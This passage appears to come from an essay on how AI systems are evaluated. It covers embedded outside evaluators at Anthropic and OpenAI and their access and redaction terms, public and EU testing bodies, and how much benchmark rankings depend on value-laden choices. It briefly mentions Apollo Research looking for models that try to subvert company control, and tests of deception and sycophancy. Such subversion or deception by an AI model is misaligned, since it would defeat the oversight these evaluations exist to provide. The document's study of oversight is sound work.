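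A company can still choose its evaluators even when their funding is independent. Anthropic and OpenAI both decide whom to admit, and experts raised this as a concern in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A company could, without paying evaluators anything, favour those whose methods or temperament suit it.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. This is the highest of three tiers. In the lowest, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit in this lowest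 tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report.

OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them.
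- METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

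Transluce's task is the most directly relevant to values in testing because it lets an outsider ask whether OpenAI measures the right thing. An outsider who checked only whether OpenAI had calculated its scores correctly would be accepting the company's definition of deception.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and approves of all four choices, but says it falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to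 other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Evaluators' formal access may be less useful if employees are afraid to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, CNBC reports. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even a mistaken belief that talking to evaluators is dangerous could keep employees quiet, and an evaluator might then take their silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

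### Who may publish

Reuters reported that in the weeks before Anthropic's announcement, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. Under the terms Anthropic then announced, it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

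METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, considers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Although Anthropic describes the report as separate from the new programme, it gives an idea of how much redactions can remove. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

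Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but readers can't judge how useful the redacted evidence would be to a competitor without seeing it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it further reasons to care about what the report contained.

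OpenAI's terms for Apollo also cover what employees say in conversation. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours while still letting readers know that something is missing. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion.

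Under these arrangements, readers must partly trust the evaluator's word, where previously they had to trust the company's. This is an improvement if the evaluator is independent, but it doesn't give readers the open evidence that Cotra wants.

### Who interprets the result

METR also reviewed Anthropic's interpretation of its own evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the part of the company's August 2026 report about the danger that AI might automate AI research. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

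The evidence was ambiguous, which seems to explain the disagreement. METR says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Lack of access doesn't explain the disagreement, since METR had seen a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data, and the two don't seem to have differed over how bad a catastrophe would be. When evidence is this ambiguous, the decision about whether a threshold has been crossed depends heavily on who has the authority to make it, and under a voluntary policy the company keeps that authority.

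An outside evaluator can correct a company's public account even without the power to overrule the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

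### Who has to act

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading technology companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary accord in which the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its pilot as part of its commitments under the accord. CNBC noted in October that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have or whom they would report to. Illinois has an audit law, and the companies it covers would still have a legal duty if they abandoned a voluntary pledge.

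A public testing body avoids some of the conflicts of interest, but it answers to politicians. The US AI Safety Institute's stated mission was to identify, measure and mitigate the risks of advanced AI. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into CAISI, which the department called "pro-innovation, pro-science". The department didn't need any company's approval for the change, which wasn't prompted by a scientific finding. A government can therefore create a friendlier CAISI, even though developers can't choose one themselves. Outsiders may also struggle to learn what a public body has stopped publishing, as Khanna's letter about the missing censorship results shows.

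CAISI also needs companies to cooperate. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026) calls this a striking turn for an administration that had promised light regulation.

The EU has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to check whether a company complies with the Act when the company's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

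Having the legal power to evaluate AI systems doesn't give a regulator the skill to do it, however. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a European taskforce to develop standards for such evaluations, and METR has a contract to advise the AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. The regulator and the companies therefore rely partly on the same small group of experts. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that its staff have also helped to write AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Their experience makes them an obvious choice, but they are helping to set the rules for their own field.

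| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Access | Publication | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Close to that of its own risk teams | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI | Varies with the task | Apollo must leave out some confidential evidence | OpenAI |
| White House accord | The company | Left open | Left open | The company |
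| CAISI's agreements | The US government | Agreed with each company | CAISI has published some results | The company, unless another agency has power to act |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission | Compulsory, including source code | No general duty to publish | The Commission, which can order changes and fine |

No arrangement in the table is best on every count. The EU has the most legal force, but it doesn't have to publish its findings. METR can publish a great deal about Anthropic but can't make the company do anything. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) adds that evaluation should have a legal basis and continue while a system is in use, and a four-month pilot meets neither condition.

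Test results can also gain legal force indirectly. Executive Order 14319 gives tests of political bias some weight through federal contracts. Tort law, under which people sue for harm, is the area of law most likely to govern injuries from AI, according to Hurwitz and Lu's *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026). Courts often treat an industry's standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If they treated common safety benchmarks the same way, a test that a few companies had chosen and no legislature had voted on could help decide whether an injured person gets compensation.

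### What a citizens' jury can settle

Abdu and Jacobs want the people affected by AI to help decide what evaluations should measure. Two British citizens' juries show how this can work. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues convened them for *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Each jury had 18 members, chosen to reflect the general public, and met for five days. The jurors considered three AI systems; the more accurate a system was, the less it could explain about its decisions. They then voted on which system they would prefer in each of four situations, two in health care and two in other areas, such as screening job applicants.

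In health care the jurors preferred accuracy to explanations, contrary to a common assumption among professionals that patients would insist on an explanation. In the other cases they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. They reasoned, sensibly, that a wrong diagnosis can do great harm, whereas a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and that explanations help people find bias. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, drew on the juries for guidance it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, which advises organisations to fit their explanations to the setting. The juries influenced this advice but did not set a minimum accuracy or ban anything.

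A jury like this can lend legitimacy to a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, because the people who will live with the loss have a better claim to choose than the company selling the system. That claim is weaker if the organisers have narrowed the options beforehand, as they did here by choosing the three systems, the four situations and the witnesses. Thirty-six people also can't consent for everyone else, so their verdict needs an elected or otherwise accountable body to adopt it.

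The jurors could decide how much accuracy was worth giving up, but their vote couldn't settle how accurate a system was. A jury could properly rule that a hospital's chatbot may fail no more than once in a thousand questions. But if the test's error were larger than that limit, as it was in Levy and Perl's check on a language model, the hospital couldn't tell whether the chatbot met it.

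## How far the results depend on the choices

If every reasonable set of choices led to the same verdict on a chatbot, people with different values could all accept it. Some philosophers argue that values are unavoidable whenever a system learns from data, but their argument doesn't show how often a different choice would change a result. Researchers have tested this by changing the data, labels and metrics and checking whether the same models still rank highest.

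### From underdetermination to values

Johnson sets aside biased data and commercial pressure, and asks whether even a superhuman engineer could design a learning algorithm free of moral and political values. Her main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learning algorithm uses known cases to draw conclusions about new ones.
2. The known cases always fit more than one conclusion, which is the problem of underdetermination.
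3. The algorithm therefore needs an assumption that doesn't come from the data, such as a preference for simple patterns.
4. Nobody can justify preferring one such assumption to another without relying on social or political values.
5. Those values are therefore part of the algorithm's design.

Suppose a developer trains a filter on examples of dangerous requests that are all in English and all mention a weapon. The examples fit the rule "block requests that mention weapons", but they also fit "block English requests that mention weapons", so they don't determine whether the filter should block a Spanish request that mentions a weapon.

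Few philosophers dispute the first three steps, so the argument depends on the fourth. Johnson supports it with Longino's argument that even consistency with accepted theory isn't politically neutral. Someone content with the accepted theories will value that consistency, but someone who thinks those theories have helped to oppress women will want new ones to depart from them.

Johnson also argues that an epistemic value such as simplicity can take on the politics of its setting. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, which left many unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson attributes the mistake to a preference for simplicity, which in practice meant treating men's bodies as the standard. The case shows that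 simplicity can have political effects. But the error was factual, and more accurate research was enough to reveal it.

Dotan, who with Milli criticised how researchers compare methods, reached a similar conclusion in 2021. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that Dotan relied on the mathematical "no-free-lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method does well in every possible situation. Suppose only ten requests are possible and the filter was trained on eight of them. The other two could each be dangerous or harmless, which makes four possibilities. Whatever the filter predicts, it will be right about both in one of the four, about one in two of them, and about neither in the last. If all four are equally likely, a carefully trained filter will do no better on those two requests than random guessing.

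Dotan concludes that accuracy can't favour one hypothesis over another without further assumptions. Other epistemic values, such as simplicity, would then need a justification that doesn't rely on accuracy, and she thinks non-epistemic values are natural candidates to provide one.

Sterkenburg objects that treating all the possibilities as equally likely amounts to assuming there is nothing to learn. If dangerous requests tend to resemble one another, some of the four possibilities are much more likely than others. He accepts that every method still needs some assumption, because weaker versions of the theorem show that. But he thinks Johnson and Dotan both infer too quickly that a method which needs an assumption also needs values.

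### What can fill the gap

A design choice can also rest on a belief about the subject. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. They assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere, and that a digit remains the same digit if it moves slightly. They designed the network around these assumptions, which limited the rules it could learn. Sterkenburg points out that the reason for the design was epistemic, since the team believed these claims about images were true.

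A sceptic can ask what justifies those claims, and then what justifies the answer, until no reasons are left. In the eighteenth century, David Hume raised this problem for all reasoning from experience. Political values don't solve it either, since a commitment to equality can't justify expecting new digits to resemble old ones if nothing else can.

Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that non-epistemic choices are inevitable in practice. LeCun's team wanted the network to misread as few digits as possible, but its training method couldn't work directly with a count of mistakes, so the team minimised the squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones. The goal of accuracy didn't require that substitute, and part of its appeal was that a computer could handle it. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical considerations belong with moral and political values.

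It seems better to distinguish making a value judgement from making a choice that affects people. An engineer who picks a formula because it is easy to compute hasn't taken a position on who should bear a risk, even if the formula later harms some people more than others. So a choice can rest on something other than a moral or political value, such as a fact about the subject, convenience, habit or, as with the seeds of sparse autoencoders, chance.

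In a safety test, the goal often reflects a moral value. Suppose a developer trains a filter for dangerous requests to treat a missed danger as ten times as bad as a false alarm. They can't derive the number ten from facts about the requests. Sterkenburg mostly assumes that such goals are set before learning begins, but he admits that setting goals and learning are hard to separate in real projects.

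### Neutral with respect to an aim

In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2024) counts a system as neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in its results. A search engine that aims at relevance isn't neutral if it moves its owner's products up the page. By this standard, even truth can be an outside value. In December 2016, Google's top result for a question about whether the Holocaust happened was a neo-Nazi page denying it. The page was relevant to the question. An engine that aimed only at relevance would depart from neutrality if it demoted the page for being false, so this kind of neutrality is worth having only if the system's aim is worth pursuing.

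Phillips-Brown argues that a search engine that ranks pages only by relevance can't be completely neutral, because relevance has several dimensions. Suppose a curious child searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form, while another says less about that but covers Hurricane Katrina, which people discuss much more often than most hurricanes. Relevance doesn't determine how to weigh detail against popularity, so some other value has to. He finds the same problem in systems that need an arbitrary threshold, such as one that sorts foster children into low, medium and high risk. He concludes that neutrality is impossible for many systems and perhaps most.

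Choosing at random doesn't avoid the value judgement. Suppose a newspaper can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws one name from all six, the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it draws a party first and then a candidate from that party, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican has a one-in-eight chance. The newspaper still has to decide whether to be neutral between candidates or between parties.

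The argument applies readily to safety, since one chatbot may give better medical advice while another may protect passwords better. It assumes that some comparisons have no correct weighting, which a few philosophers dispute. Even if the assumption is right, the weighting matters only when each option is better in some respect. A page that is more detailed, more popular and closer to the topic than another will rank higher under any sensible weights. So a system can fail to be neutral even though most of its ranking would be the same whatever values its designers held. Researchers can check whether this is true of a particular test.

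### Rankings that survive new data

Some of the best evidence for stable rankings comes from image recognition. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a collection of pictures meant to differ drastically from ImageNet. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, it matched ImageNet only in scale and number of classes. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained well-known network designs on the new pictures from scratch, so nothing the networks had learned from ImageNet could carry over.

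The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier designs by about as much as it had there. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the comparison covered six designs, which can be ordered in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. Salaudeen and Hardt also found the same order when they adapted networks that already had some training.

Absolute scores are much less stable. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt studied a version of ImageNet with pictures selected by caption alone. Models trained on the original ImageNet did significantly worse on this version. Shirali and Hardt explain that people who choose pictures by looking at them tend to keep stereotypical ones, which are easier to recognise.

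These results support the case for neutrality when the question is which design is best, since people who disagreed about which pictures belong in a test could still agree on the answer. But a hospital deciding whether a chatbot fails too often needs the failure rate itself, and rates change more than rankings when the data change.

The six designs were also successive improvements made over several years, so they may have been easy to rank. Rankings of more closely matched models can be stable too, at least when the new data resemble the old. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues retested models on their remade ImageNet test set. On one version of the new set, none of the 13 best models moved by more than one place, although only 1.6 percentage points had separated the first from the thirteenth on the original.

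Changing the labels had more effect. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models against a corrected set of labels. The old scores predicted the new ones well for the less accurate half of the models, but less well for the better ones. Several models agreed with the corrected labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. Among models that accurate, a higher score on the original test may partly reflect agreement with its labelling mistakes.

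### Rankings that change

The order of models can also change with the kind of task. *LOVM* (2023) compares ways of predicting which image model will do best on a new dataset. Using the ImageNet ranking as the prediction gives the same order for every dataset, so it misses how the order changes between datasets.

In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) found similar changes within a single language test. They used 125 models' answers to SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, and ten models' answers to MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They sorted each test's items by a property such as difficulty, divided them into ten groups, and checked whether each group ranked the models differently from random samples of the same size. About one group in twenty would differ by chance.

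| Items sorted by | Groups with a different ranking, SQuAD | Groups with a different ranking, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Disagreement among human annotators | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Length | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Two of the best models on SQuAD had the same overall score, but one did better on easy questions and the other on hard ones. Which model suits a buyer better depends on the questions the buyer's users ask. The experiment exaggerates the problem somewhat, because few people would build a test entirely from the hardest tenth of the questions. Kovatchev and Lease also found that scores changed more than rankings, as in the image studies.

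Some apparent changes of rank are probably noise. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) ranks 16 image-and-text models, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, on three related measures. The two measures that disagreed most put 39 of the 120 pairs of models in opposite orders, but only four of these reversals were statistically robust, and all four were between models in the same family. Counting all 39 would greatly overstate how much the choice of measure mattered.

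### Why safety rankings may be less stable

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared tests of safety with tests of *capability* (general ability). They combined the results of 26 chatbots on 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each chatbot, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between them, about 71%. They then measured how closely the ranking by this score matched the ranking on each safety benchmark, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

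| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

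The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a tester who replaced one with another would usually get a broadly similar ranking. The safety benchmarks in the table did not agree in this way, and different definitions of safety can produce nearly opposite rankings. A tester who measured safety with ETHICS would tend to rank the more capable models as safer, while one who used the sycophancy test would tend to rank them as less safe.

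Results for even one narrow property can depend on the metric. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that one measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20.

A simple case shows why. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while model B is right 90% of the time and always reports 100%. A is perfectly calibrated, so its calibration error is 0, and B's is 0.1. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

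A: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

B: 0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (1 − 0)² = 0.10

Lower is better on both measures, so A does better on calibration error and B does better on the Brier score. The Brier score also depends on how often a system is right, and B is right more often. The choice between them is technical, because anyone who wants to measure calibration alone has a good reason to use calibration error.

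The correlations come from models released in 2024 or earlier, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, and may be quite different now. The sample also ranged from very small models to fairly large ones, and correlations are usually weaker among models of similar ability. Evidence from 2026 only partly supports the contrast between safety and capability. Gringras found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 swapped places on sycophancy when the answer options were removed, but Hardy and colleagues found that some capability rankings also changed a great deal with the harness.

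A ranking can also be stable but measure the wrong property. TruthfulQA would rank many models in much the same order as a test of general knowledge, so a company could accurately report that its larger model scored higher but wrongly present this as progress on honesty. Ren and colleagues call such claims "safetywashing". A test that correlates highly with capability scores adds little information beyond those scores, though it can still be relevant to safety, since a chatbot that knows more medicine will probably give fewer dangerous answers. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is a good measure of safety.

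### Finding out which choices matter

To find out how far a verdict depends on the choices behind it, a tester can list the defensible options for each choice, repeat the analysis with every combination, and report which conclusions hold in all of them. Statisticians call this *sensitivity analysis*.

Take chatbots A and B from the earlier example of weighting failures, and add a third, C. Of 1,000 minor-harm and 1,000 severe-harm requests, A fails on 10% and 1%, B on 4% and 2%, and C on 12% and 3%. A also gives unreadable answers to another 20 of the severe-harm requests, C to another 10, and B to none. The tester isn't sure whether a severe failure should count the same as a minor one or ten times as much, or whether unreadable answers should count as safe. Adding the two failure rates, with the severe one multiplied by its weight, gives these scores, where lower is safer:

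| Weight of a severe failure | Unreadable answers count as | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| 1 | Unsafe | 13 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | Safe | 20 | 24 | 42 |
| 10 | Unsafe | 40 | 24 | 52 |

C comes last in every row, so the tester can reject it without settling either question. If all failures have the same weight, B is safest however the unreadable answers are counted. With a weight of 10, the result depends on A's 20 unreadable answers. A is safer than B if fewer than four of them are unsafe, and B is safer if more than four are. The disagreement about weights is moral, but how many of the unreadable answers are unsafe is a factual question that the tester could settle in an afternoon by reading them.

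B wins in three of the four rows, but this doesn't mean it is 75% likely to be the safest. If the tester added a weight of 20, B would win in four of the six rows, although nobody would have learned anything new about the chatbots.

The method's main weakness is that somebody has to decide which options are defensible. A company that wanted to sell B could leave out the weight of 10, and B would then win every time. A conclusion can also hold in every row because all the rows share a mistake. If the tester wrote all 2,000 requests in correct English, no choice of weights would show how the chatbots treat people who can't write it. Changing a weight takes seconds, whereas collecting new questions or hiring different physicians is expensive, so testers are likely to vary the weights and keep the same questions and physicians.

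A simpler proposal is for testers to disclose their values. Readers need this to know that a choice exists, but they can't learn from disclosure alone whether the choice affected the result. They may also ignore it. The BBQ bias test, for example, includes one set of questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but according to Ren and colleagues, developers including Google DeepMind presented scores on that set as a measure of safety.

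Another approach is to separate legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. Phillips-Brown distinguishes values that *override* a system's aim from values that *complement* it by settling what the aim leaves open. In his view, Google let other values override its search engine's aim when it ranked its own shopping service above rivals that deserved a higher place, a practice for which the European Union fined it €2.42 billion in 2017. A tester who hid some of B's failures would also override the aim of measuring safety. Choosing between weights of 1 and 10 would complement that aim if it really leaves the weight open.

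For a value that complements the aim, Phillips-Brown recommends asking whether it is a legitimate influence in itself and what results it would produce. Sensitivity analysis helps only with the second question. It can show that a company's preferred weight makes B the winner, but not whether the company was entitled to choose that weight. A commercial motive doesn't by itself make the choice illegitimate. Sterkenburg repeats an example from the philosopher Zina Ward, in which a politician who owns a nursing home votes for more generous care for the elderly because he will profit, although there are good reasons for the policy. Similarly, a company might choose a weight of 1 because it will profit and still be able to defend the choice, but it would have to explain why a severe harm should count no more than a minor one.
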